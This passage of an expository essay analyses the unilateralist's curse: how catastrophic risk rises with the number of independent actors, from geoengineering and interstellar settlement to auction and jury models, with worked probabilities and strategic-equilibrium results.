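| 100 governments, and the research can move | 9.5% | almost 100% |

On average, 200 laboratories do the research in each of the first two worlds, so the risks in the first year are nearly equal, but they diverge over a century. The single government has an 80% chance of banning the research everywhere, and if it does, the risk ends. Among a hundred governments, about twenty will permit the research, and their laboratories will add risk every year.

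In the last row, all 1,000 laboratories move to wherever the research is legal, and at least one government is almost certain to allow it. Nozick's framework makes this row more realistic because it guarantees the right to leave one's community, which protects dissenters but also lets a scientist escape a safety rule. The contrast is greater when the decision is itself the harmful act, as with an aerosol release. A single government then has a 20% chance of causing the harm, while at least one of a hundred is almost certain to.

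The table assumes that the governments decide independently. If they all read the same evidence in the same way, they will all permit or all forbid the research, and a hundred governments are no more dangerous than one. The table also assumes that a single government would be as cautious as a typical small one. If a single government had an 85% chance of permitting the research, it would be as dangerous over the century as the hundred in the second row. *N* therefore counts decisions that could have gone differently, some of which will be honest errors of judgement.

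### Independent star settlements

Settling other stars would make *N* extremely large. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that the first settlements would found others until independent civilisations filled the galaxy, and that over a long enough time, one of them would trigger something that destroys them all. Stone later explained that "probably" in the title meant a chance of just over 50%.

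People usually expect space settlement to make humanity safer, because a disaster on one planet would leave survivors on the others. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* compares this with a species that lives in separate patches. Each local population eventually dies out, but migrants from elsewhere resettle its territory, so the species can persist indefinitely as long as the populations don't all die out at the same time.

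In a comment on Stone's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord combined the two effects in a simple model. In each century, every planet has a 10% chance of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation on all the planets. As long as one planet survives, its people can resettle the rest.

| Planets | Chance that all fail separately in the same century | Chance that one destroys all | Total per century |
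|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

In this model, the first few planets greatly reduce the total risk, which is lowest at about six. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection. Even so, a civilisation on 100,000 planets is slightly safer than one on a single planet. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but it shows how risk can first fall and then rise as settlement spreads.

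If people settled 100 billion star systems and wanted a total risk of 1% a century, each system's share would be one in ten trillion. Ord had long favoured a common constitution to stop settlements from attacking one another, but says it would not be enough here, because peaceful, well-meaning settlements can still have accidents. Ord adds that only the objective probability has to be this low. As in the earlier case of shared uncertainty, if the laws of physics rule a catastrophe out, its probability is zero in every settlement, even if physicists are only 99% sure of those laws.

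Ord doubts that risk grows with population in the same way as it does with the number of settlements. A well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens, so doubling its population would not necessarily double the risk. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might double it, because any one of them could decide that avoiding the risk is not a priority. Ord's examples of settlements too harmless to count towards *N* include low-technology utopias and virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside them.

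#### Whether such hazards exist

The argument requires an unstoppable hazard that can spread from one star system to all the others. The clearest candidate is vacuum decay. In empty space, the fields that make up the universe may be in a state that is only metastable, meaning that a lower-energy state exists. If some region fell into the lower state, the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

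Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 researchers and received 20 replies. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% probability that the vacuum is metastable, with answers ranging from about 0% to 95%. Asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay of a metastable vacuum, eleven answered 0% and five answered 90% or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8% for this question, but by its own breakdown the average should be at least 25%, because the other answers include one of 50% and one of 10%. Opinion was so divided that neither average describes a typical respondent's view.

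Several of those who answered 0% argued that the young universe was hot and dense enough to have set off the decay already, if anything could. Those who gave high probabilities reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone's essay, disputes that inference with the example of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

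Stone and colleagues stress that their survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities. *Destroying the universe* considers it very unlikely that anyone could trigger vacuum decay with the resources of Earth or even the solar system. But it argues that if vacuum decay can be triggered deliberately at all, leaving space settlement unregulated would be unwise, because any sufficiently advanced civilisation could trigger it alone.

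Stone's other main candidate is self-replicating spacecraft that hunt down civilisations. These at least seem possible to build, but defenders might be able to stop them. Finnveden expects an advanced society to detect and destroy them before they became strong enough to threaten it. Destroying a distant target takes a narrow beam or a precisely aimed projectile, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Finnveden gives less than even odds that attackers would have the advantage in space. Stone argued in the essay that they would, but in a sequel thought basic physics favours defenders, though it is hard to say by how much.

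Much of the argument therefore depends on vacuum decay and on hazards that nobody has thought of yet. The number of settlements does not matter if all of these are physically impossible, but Ord's arithmetic applies in full if even one is possible, has no defence, and can be triggered by settlements.

#### Monitors and distance

Another commenter, Buck, expects people to solve the problem by sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Finnveden agrees that something like this is likely, because interstellar settlement is slow and difficult enough for very capable AI to be developed first and work out a solution. Stone replies that a single hasty expedition could start an expansion that spreads by itself and might be hard to catch up with.

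Monitors would change the calculation by making the settlements less independent. Each of 100 billion monitors would need to be almost perfect if their failures were unrelated. But identical monitors would tend to succeed or fail together, so the total risk would be much closer to the risk of a single monitor failing. A flaw in the shared design could expose every settlement at once. In the sequel, Stone similarly argues that if star systems all ran the same program, the probability of catastrophe would be close to either 0 or 1.

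Distance is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because a disaster that spreads at the speed of light can still travel between spacecraft that are flying apart at close to that speed. Jelle Donders suggested that spacecraft leaving in opposite directions would separate at almost twice the speed of light, so no disaster could catch them all. Dan Keys pointed out that velocities do not add up in that way. Two probes travelling in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light have a relative speed of about 0.94 times the speed of light. The expansion of the universe would put them out of each other's reach only after about 20 billion years, a figure that Keys took from an AI model and Donders thought accurate. Until then, Donders conceded, civilisation might survive such a disaster only as a thin shell of settlements moving outwards ahead of it.

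In the sequel, Stone looks for rules that would avoid the danger without giving up settlement. He argues that catastrophe becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and free to diverge, so removing any one of these conditions would help. For example, if vacuum decay takes more energy than a single star can supply, limiting how many stars each civilisation may control would be enough to prevent it. Such a limit could belong to a minimal framework, since it would leave settlements free to live as they liked within their borders.

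Enforcing the limit on energy is harder. An enforcer strong enough to stop any settlement from exceeding the limit would also have the power to cause the catastrophe, and Stone worries that it would threaten freedom and might become corrupt. If the settlements policed one another instead, a few that thought the limit foolish could pool their stars and break it. Stone thinks the most likely trigger is a deliberate act by someone who wants to end suffering on a vast scale. A limit on energy would stop that person as surely as it would prevent an accident, but safer equipment would not stop them.

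## The unilateralist's curse when each actor trusts its own judgement

Safer equipment does not help against an honest misjudgement either. Bostrom and colleagues isolate this danger in a model with no accidents or conflicts of interest.

### The model

An initiative, such as an aerosol release, has a true value *V*\*, which is its net effect on the common good. None of the *N* actors knows *V*\*, so each forms an estimate *V*\* + *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is a random error independent of the others' errors. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. The actors are naive, meaning that each goes ahead whenever its own estimate is above zero. If even one goes ahead, the whole effect occurs.

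If *V*\* is negative, an actor approves the initiative by mistake when its error is larger than −*V*\*, the amount needed to lift the estimate above zero. It holds back with probability *F*(−*V*\*), and all *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

This is the earlier formula for accidents, with the per-actor risk *p* equal to 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The risk *p* now depends on how harmful the initiative is and how badly actors tend to misjudge it.

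Suppose *V*\* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *F*(1) is 0.841, so a single actor goes ahead by mistake 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841⁴, or about 50%. It is 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The table gives other values.

| True value | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
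|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

The values are measured in units of the typical error, so the fairly low risk in the bottom row applies to real catastrophes only if actors can judge the harm fairly accurately. If the typical error doubles, an initiative in the third row moves to the second, and the risk from five actors rises from 11% to 58%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that rare disasters are especially hard to judge. There is little data on them, so conclusions depend on each actor's choice of model, and opinions differ widely. One of Armstrong's examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

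In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that *P* rises towards 1 as actors are added, unless no actor can overestimate the initiative's value by enough to think it worthwhile. For example, if nobody can overestimate by more than 2, an initiative worth −3 will not go ahead however many actors consider it.

A good initiative is more likely to go ahead when more actors can undertake it. A single actor wrongly rejects an initiative worth +1 in 16% of cases, but five actors all reject it only once in 10,000. Adding naive actors therefore makes them much less likely to block a good initiative but much more likely to carry out a bad one, and the net effect depends on how common and how damaging bad initiatives are. If every initiative is worth either +1 or −1, five naive actors do better than one as long as more than about 73% of initiatives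 are good. If each harmful initiative did a hundred times as much damage, and was just as easy to misjudge, more than 99.6% would have to be good for five actors to do better.

### Why nobody needs to be biased

An actor picked at random is as likely to underestimate the initiative's value as to overestimate it. But the initiative goes ahead if the highest of the *N* estimates is above zero, and the highest estimate is usually too high. The expected highest error is 0 for one actor, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. When *V*\* is −1, somebody acts if the highest error exceeds 1. With four actors the expected highest error is about 1, so the odds that somebody acts are about even.

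A single decision-maker can make the same mistake. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which someone estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average.

The expected highest error grows more and more slowly as actors are added, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred actors and 3.2 for a thousand. Even among a thousand actors, an initiative worth −5 has only a 0.03% chance of going ahead.

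The average estimate, by contrast, becomes more accurate as actors are added. With twenty actors and a true value of −1, it would be above zero only about four times in a million. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says roughly that a large group of independent judges, each more often right than wrong, will tend to be right collectively. A larger group also contains more extreme individual opinions, and in a unilateralist situation the most favourable one determines the outcome.

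The curse remains even when actors tend to be cautious. If every actor underestimates by 1 on average, an initiative worth −1 looks like one worth −2. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead with it is still 37% with twenty actors and 90% with a hundred. The curse is milder if someone can undo the action, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing it uses resources, and that actors who disagree might keep reversing one another's work.

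### The winner's curse

Economists knew of a similar problem in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who described it in 1971. Several oil companies bid for drilling rights to a tract that would be worth the same to each of them. Their experts' estimates may be correct on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and so tends to pay too much. The engineers remarked that a company could be happy to beat two or three rivals but should worry if it beat fifty.

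They suspected that this had happened in the Gulf of Mexico, where the industry had earned less than a local credit union would have paid. Later studies reached different conclusions about whether the companies had lost money. Thaler reports that Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 leases and found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau made different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices and found that the companies had made profits. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had scaled down all their bids.

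Experiments show the effect more clearly. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the winners still overpaid, with an average bid of $10.01. Kagel and Levin found that bidders in small groups usually made money, while those in groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction. Bidders in the larger groups bid more aggressively, although having more rivals was a reason to bid cautiously.

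The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse have the same structure, but the actors have different aims. A bidder wants a bargain for itself, while the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model want to do good for everybody. The losses also fall on different people. A company that overpays loses its own money, and if it overpays often enough it will run out and stop bidding. A nation that releases harmful aerosols shares the harm with the whole world, so there is much less to stop it from making the same kind of mistake again.

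### The spoiler case

The curse also works in reverse, when an initiative needs everyone and any one actor can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr had to stay. A treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it has the same structure.

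If each actor takes part only when its own estimate is positive, all *N* do so with probability (1 − *F*(−*V*\*))ᴺ. When errors are symmetric, 1 − *F*(−*V*\*) equals *F*(*V*\*), so the probability that someone blocks the initiative is

1 − *F*(*V*\*)ᴺ.

This is the original formula with the sign of *V*\* reversed. The outcome now depends on the lowest estimate, which is usually too low. An initiative worth +1 fails 16% of the time if it needs one actor's consent, 58% if it needs five and 97% if it needs twenty.

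If the five countries with a veto in the United Nations Security Council cared only about the common good but judged separately, they would block 58% of the resolutions worth +1 and let through one in 10,000 of those worth −1.

The same act can be described as undertaking one thing or as spoiling another. A nation that releases aerosols into the atmosphere also spoils a joint effort not to release any. The calculation is the same under either description, because it depends only on which outcome a single actor can bring about.

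### Ability, independence and naivety

*N* counts only actors that could carry out the initiative. Armstrong accepts the argument and supposes that most cities could afford an aerosol release, but thinks it very unlikely that a city would attempt one over the objections of the rest of the world. States would negotiate first, exchanging information and estimates. Other institutions catch errors later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects can safely pass it on to the next stage of development, because several later stages test for such problems and one mistaken approval is not enough to cause harm. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has no such safeguards, as with extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies.

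The actors able to go ahead may also be unusually optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some actors lack the means only because they judged the initiative a bad idea and never developed them. If twenty nations consider an initiative worth −1, and only those with positive estimates build the aircraft for it, about three will do so on average. An observer who counted three capable nations and applied the formula would put the risk at 40%, but all three have already overestimated the initiative's value.

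The result also depends on independent errors. To see what shared mistakes do, split each error into two parts:

*d*ᵢ = √*ρ* × *s* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *e*ᵢ.

Here *s* is an error that all the actors share, perhaps because they rely on the same climate model, and *e*ᵢ is the actor's own error. Both are standard normal, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two actors' total errors. The shared error moves all the estimates up or down together, so it doesn't change the expected gap between the highest estimate and the average one. The expected highest error is therefore √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be if the errors were independent. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, show more generally how to derive such quantities from the independent case.

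With *ρ* = 0.5, the expected highest error among twenty actors falls from 1.87 to 1.32, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with an initiative worth −1 falls from 97% to 65%. With *ρ* = 1, that chance is 16% for any number of actors, but in those cases all twenty approve, so a vote would not stop the initiative. A commenter on the critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly argues that if 90% of a population takes its opinions from the same guru, their agreement amounts to one judgement rather than millions.

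Pooling separate evidence works much better than relying on one source. If five actors with independent errors average their estimates and all act on the result, the risk falls from 58% to 1.3%. Sharing one estimate stops the risk from rising with the number of actors, and the average is also more accurate than any single estimate.

Finally, the actors have to be naive. Each could reason that its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint is a sign that the initiative is harmful. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that actors who reason this way will not simply follow their own judgement. Many people find such reasoning difficult. Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 business students bid for a company whose owners knew its value and would sell only if the offer was at least that high. On average, any positive bid lost money. The students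 played twenty rounds for real money, with feedback after each, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less. Experienced organisations may do better. The essay on rational unilateralists cites a later study that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions.

### Different values without any mistake

All of this assumes that *V*\* is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that twenty nations know exactly what the aerosols will do, but the effects suit some of them better than others. Nation *i* gains −1 + *d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is now a real difference in climate or priorities rather than an error. Each nation releases the aerosols if it would gain. The formula is the same, so there is again a 97% chance that at least one nation releases them, even though the twenty together would on average lose 20.

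Better information makes a release much less likely when the nations want the same thing. Halving their typical error cuts the chance from 97% to 37%, and halving it again cuts it to 0.06%. When they want different things and already know the facts, more research changes nothing. If they did not yet know the facts, research might even encourage a release by convincing a hesitant nation that it would gain. One way to tell the two cases apart is that a mistaken nation would regret acting once it learned all the consequences, while a nation with different interests would not.

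Weitzman's free-driver model treats the amount of cooling as a choice as well. If each nation *i* prefers the level *x*ᵢ, and the others cannot easily reverse what it does, everybody gets the level

*y* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

If five equally populous nations want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5°C of cooling, they all get 1.5°C. This satisfies only the nation that wanted 1.5°C, which Weitzman calls the dominant free driver. He somewhat arbitrarily counts a degree too much as three times as bad as a degree too little, with weights of ¾ and ¼. The total loss is then 3.6, compared with 0.68 with no cooling and 0.63 at the best level, 0.2°C.

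A nation with strong enough reasons to act may influence the outcome without acting. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) argues that one country's credible threat to cool the planet by itself may lead other countries to organise a joint programme first.

Some writers also use the name "unilateralist's curse" for conflicts of this kind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies it to a race between rivals. The actors who most distrust the other side's precautions have the strongest incentive to deploy first, because they believe that someone else will otherwise deploy more dangerously. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, by contrast, an actor is less likely to act if it expects more harm. Convincing everyone that the danger is serious would therefore prevent honest mistakes but could speed up a race.

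A self-interested actor can also be mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues note that its decision may be bad for the common good because its interests differ from everyone else's, or because it overestimates what it will gain.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy called the principle of conformity for any actor who is working for the common good and could undertake or block an initiative alone. Such an actor should become less likely to do so, by just enough that, if everyone in the same position did the same, there would on average be neither too many initiatives nor too few. Where any one actor can block an initiative, this means being slower to block it.

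Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways of following the principle. First, the actors can share their data and reasoning to try to reach agreement. This may be impossible if they do not know who the others are, and self-defeating if the dispute is about whether to reveal dangerous information. Fully informed people may also still disagree. Second, each actor can adjust its belief to allow for the chance that it is the most optimistic of the group, which requires no communication but a good deal of statistical reasoning. Third, the actors can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but deferring to the group in what they do, for example by accepting the result of a vote.

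The principle is meant for people who share a goal, so it gives a nation that knowingly prefers a cooler climate no reason to hold back. It can also help people who do harm. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who believe that their cartel serves the common good. Any one of them could wreck it by leaving, and society is better off if none defers to the rest.

It is also unclear whether people are too ready to act alone in the first place. The working paper points out that where pressure to conform already makes them too timid, the curse may offset some of that timidity, so removing it could make matters worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such pressure is still strong, since dissenters risk lawsuits, lost funding and worse, and that people who want to stop a project should point to its specific harms. This is persuasive for most of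 science and business, where a bad idea usually does little harm and can be abandoned. It is much weaker for hazards that reach everyone, because a single mistake can outweigh the gains from a great many good initiatives.

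## What changes when actors allow for the curse

An actor that knows about the curse can allow for it without talking to anyone. Suppose that several scientists have each discovered how to make a virus more dangerous, and one of them thinks publishing would do more good than harm. That scientist's choice matters only if all the others keep quiet, because otherwise the secret gets out anyway. But if the others do keep quiet, they have probably considered the same question and reached the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the scientist is wrong. It is therefore sensible for the scientist to decide as if they already knew the others had kept quiet, even if everyone has to decide at the same moment and can't see what the others choose.

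Game theorists call an actor decisive when its choice settles the outcome. A strategic actor, unlike a naive one, allows for what being decisive implies. Careful bidders at auctions reason the same way. They bid what they would expect the item to be worth if their estimate were the highest, which is less than the estimate itself.

### A higher bar for each actor

Bostrom and colleagues work out how much more cautious each actor should be in a simple case. The true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad ones are equally common. Each actor's error has the same distribution. Everybody goes ahead only on an estimate above a common threshold *T*, and the best threshold is the one that maximises the expected result for the group,

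E[*V*\* × (1 − *F*(*T* − *V*\*)ᴺ)].

The part in brackets is the probability that at least one estimate exceeds *T*. If *T* is the best threshold, an actor who estimates exactly *T* and learns that all the other estimates are lower expects the initiative to have a value of zero.

A single actor should use a threshold of 0, but two actors should each use 0.54 and four should each use 1. With four actors, the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody undertakes an initiative worth −1 from 50% to 9%. But it also causes more false rejections, in which the actors hold back from something beneficial. All four now pass over an initiative worth +1 in 6% of cases, which naive actors would almost never do.

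These thresholds assume that the actors know how many of them there are, how large their errors tend to be and how common good initiatives are. They also assume that the errors are independent and that all the actors use the same threshold. The right threshold depends heavily on background beliefs. A lone actor that thinks the average initiative is worth −1 should require an estimate above 1, but if it thinks the average is +1, any estimate above −1 is enough. Two communities could therefore both reason well and still disagree about a proposal. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often apply the method, because human reasoning only approximates the ideal and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number.

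### Why neither following one's signal nor keeping quiet is stable

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* treats the problem as a game, using the jury model from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may take that as evidence of guilt and vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring unanimity can therefore lead juries to convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The scientists' problem has the same form, because one scientist can publish alone just as one juror can block a conviction.

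Suppose there are 15 scientists, and publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is right with probability *p* = 0.75. They all want the same outcome, and they consider a false approval (publishing something harmful) as bad as a false rejection. Each therefore favours publication if the chance that it is good exceeds *q* = 0.5.

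Acting on one's own signal is not an equilibrium. If everyone did so, a scientist with a favourable signal would be decisive only when the other 14 had all received unfavourable ones. The favourable signal cancels one of these, and each of the remaining 13 multiplies the odds against publication by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 3. The probability that publication is good is then

1/(1 + 3¹³),

or about 1 in 1.6 million. A scientist who expected the others to follow their signals should therefore keep quiet. Even with three scientists the probability is only 25%.

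Universal silence is not an equilibrium either. If the others would keep quiet whatever they had seen, a scientist learns nothing from their silence. One with a favourable signal therefore still puts the chance that publication is good at 75%, and should publish. Universal silence would be stable only if the scientists required more than 75% confidence before publishing.

What remains, if all the scientists follow the same strategy, is for those with a favourable signal to publish some of the time. In the equilibrium that the essay derives, each of them publishes with probability

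*r* = (*A* − 1)/(*pA* − (1 − *p*)), where *A* = [(1 − *q*)*p*/(*q*(1 − *p*))]^(1/(*n* − 1)).

For the 15 scientists, *r* is about 15%, so most optimists keep quiet too and silence is now only weak evidence of harm. Each scientist keeps quiet 96% of the time if publication would be harmful and 89% of the time if it would be good, so one silence shifts the odds towards harm by a factor of only 1.08. Fourteen silences together shift them by a factor of 3, which exactly offsets the optimist's own favourable signal. Randomising is stable because the optimist then faces even odds and has no reason to prefer either choice.

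### What happens as strategic actors multiply

The table applies the same formula to groups of other sizes.

| Actors | Chance that an optimist acts | Harmful act happens | Good act missed | Harmful act happens if all are naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 6% | 44% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 76% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| 100 | 2% | 42% | 19% | almost 100% |

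As the number of actors grows without limit, the chance of a false approval tends to

1 − *k*^((1 − *p*)/(2*p* − 1)),

and the chance of a false rejection tends to

*k*^(*p*/(2*p* − 1)), where *k* = *q*(1 − *p*)/((1 − *q*)*p*).

Here *k* is one third, so the limits are 42% and 19%. Strategic reasoning stops the harmful act from becoming certain, but the risk remains large. Since good and bad acts are equally common, the overall error rate tends to 31%, compared with 25% for one scientist deciding alone.

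The group could do as well as the lone scientist by naming one member to decide while the others abstain. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out more generally that assigning different roles may do better than any shared strategy. He also proves that the best shared strategy is always an equilibrium, but only a weak one if it involves randomising, because any one actor can change its probabilities without affecting the group's expected result. For example, if one of the 15 scientists starts publishing on every favourable signal, the risk of a harmful publication rises from 43% to 55%, while the risk of missing a good one falls from 18% to 5%. The overall error rate doesn't change, so this scientist has no reason to stop. If a second scientist does the same, the overall rate rises from 30% to 33%.

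These figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad. If a false approval is a little over twice as bad as a false rejection, *q* is 0.7, and the limits become 12% for harmful acts and 69% for missed good ones. If a catastrophe would be a hundred times worse than losing the benefit, an actor would need to be more than 99% confident that the act is good. An actor whose signal is right only 90% of the time will then never act, because allowing for the fact that its choice is decisive can only lower its confidence. Strategic actors who recognise the stakes are therefore much safer than one would expect from the 42% figure, although they may give up nearly every benefit.

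#### Stronger evidence

The result also depends on signals being either favourable or unfavourable, with nothing in between. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) lets evidence vary continuously in strength. Jurors then don't need to randomise, because each can vote to convict when the evidence is stronger than a fixed cut-off. The 1998 draft concluded that under unanimity the probability of a mistake does not go to zero as the jury grows. The published version (2001) restricts this to cases where there is a limit to how strong one juror's evidence can be. Without such a limit, the probability of a mistake goes to zero even under unanimity.

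The difference is large. Suppose the errors in the 15 scientists' evidence are normally distributed, and each scientist would still be right 75% of the time alone. With the best common cut-off, they publish something harmful about 13% of the time and miss something good about 8% of the time. With a hundred scientists, these figures fall to about 7% and 3%. More actors now make the group safer, because only very strong evidence leads anyone to act, and such evidence is much more common when the act is good.

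Evidence about an unprecedented hazard can probably never be that strong. An extreme estimate may come from a modelling mistake rather than from unusually good data, in which case a higher cut-off offers less protection. The two-signal model may be the better guide for such hazards.

#### Imperfect reasoning

Actors may also allow for the curse only partly. Eyster and Rabin proposed a scale for this, which *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) uses to study auctions. At 0, bidders draw the correct inference from one another's behaviour, and at 1 they ignore the connection between what others do and what others know. If the 15 scientists are at 0.5 on this scale, the chance of a harmful publication rises from 43% to 65%. At about two thirds, they already behave as if fully naive, and the chance is 99%.

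People may consider the others' silence but combine it badly with their own evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, study jurors who average two probabilities of guilt, one based on their own evidence and the other on the fact that everyone else would convict. If conviction requires a belief in guilt above 50%, a large jury acquits almost every defendant. This is because a large jury nearly always contains a juror whose own evidence points firmly to innocence, and that juror's average can never be much more than 50%, however many others would convict.

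For unilateral action, this means that somebody almost always goes ahead, provided that actors hold back only when they think harm more likely than not. With catastrophes, the same habit can have the opposite effect. Suppose that actors start from even odds of harm and regard a 10% chance as too high. Even if the others' silence tells them nothing and so leaves the estimate at 50%, averaging that with the estimate from their own evidence gives at least 25%. They therefore never act, however strongly their own evidence suggests that acting is safe. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found some strategic voting in laboratory juries under unanimity, but the results above suggest that actors who only half understand the need for caution can act either too readily or too rarely.

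### Institutions in place of individual reasoning

In a 2016 response to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong asks whether individuals need to reason this way at all. He draws on an argument associated with Edmund Burke, that institutions and traditions embody collective wisdom about past problems. Armstrong writes that one need not accept Burke's philosophy to see that institutions adapt to problems and try to prevent their return. Courts, markets, politics and universities even make use of people's biases. For example, an entrepreneur may be wrong to expect success, but society can still benefit when many try.

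Decisiveness explains why the individual correction can be inappropriate in such settings. For example, the decision to send a possible malaria drug for testing affects patients only if the drug passes every later test. When the researcher's decision is decisive, then, the drug has passed those tests, which is evidence that it is good. The researcher should therefore be more willing to send it on than the initial data alone suggest. A researcher who discounted the data to allow for the curse, and then sent the drug to testers looking for the same errors, would reject too many drugs.

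Where institutions are weak, whoever is about to act bears more of the responsibility for avoiding mistakes. Armstrong cites leaded petrol, which spread in the 1920s when governments were poorly equipped to regulate pollution. Nobody was going to catch its designer's mistake, so the designer should have taken much more care. He applies the same reasoning to firms that know their regulator is corrupt or under the industry's influence. He also expects large technology companies to need more caution than small ones, because a popular product that reaches many people at once is harder to remove by regulation later.

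Existing review may also be unsuited to extreme risks. When critics challenged research that made flu viruses more dangerous, Armstrong notes, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Those methods were developed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to think they suit rare but enormous disasters. His response therefore narrows the range of cases in which actors must correct their own judgement, but they must still do so for most catastrophes that could spread from one community to all the others.

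### What communities would have to know about one another

Strategic caution works only if the actors have fairly accurate beliefs about one another, including how many there are. If each of the 15 scientists believes there are only five, optimists publish 43% of the time instead of 15%, and the chance of a harmful publication rises from 43% to 82%. If they believe there are a hundred, that chance falls to 8%, but they miss 78% of good publications.

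Communities' ability to count one another would depend on the technology. A fleet of several hundred specialised aircraft would be hard to hide, so a nation considering an aerosol release could probably tell who else was able to attempt one. Equipment for pathogen research is much easier to hide. Under a minimal framework, communities could also form, divide and acquire new technology freely, so a count might soon be out of date. Silence is ambiguous too, since a community that says nothing about an idea may have rejected it or never thought of it.

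The actors must also respect one another's judgement. If all 15 scientists think that the other 14 are incompetent, they learn nothing from the others' silence and behave naively. Partial distrust is harmful too. If 15 communities form three blocs of five, and each community takes only its own bloc's judgement seriously, then every community acts as if there were only five, and the risk of the harmful act is again 82%. Mutual respect seems especially fragile among communities that separated because they distrust each other's beliefs, although two communities that disagree about religion may still trust each other's virologists.

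A community would also be wrong to trust the others' judgements too much if those judgements were not formed independently. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, drop the usual assumption that jurors judge independently and instead assume that they all respond to the same body of evidence. Adding jurors can then establish how that evidence is best read, but it cannot correct misleading evidence. If 14 communities have declined to act after reading the same report, their decisions are weaker evidence against acting than 14 decisions based on separate investigations would be.

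Caution by some actors cannot make up for naivety in many others. If one of the 15 always follows its own signal, the rest can leave the decision to that actor, and the error rate is 25%. But if five always follow their own signals, the harmful act happens at least 76% of the time, however careful the other ten are.

Shared aims may be the hardest condition to meet. A cold country may decline to cool the planet only because it welcomes warmth, so a hot country learns little from its restraint about whether cooling would serve its own interests. Different attitudes to risk cause trouble even when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Suppose that one of the 15 communities thinks missing a benefit is four times as bad as causing the harm. It will go ahead if the chance of a benefit is above 20%. That chance is still 25% after an unfavourable signal, so if the other 14 never act, this community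 acts whatever its evidence shows, and their restraint gives no protection.

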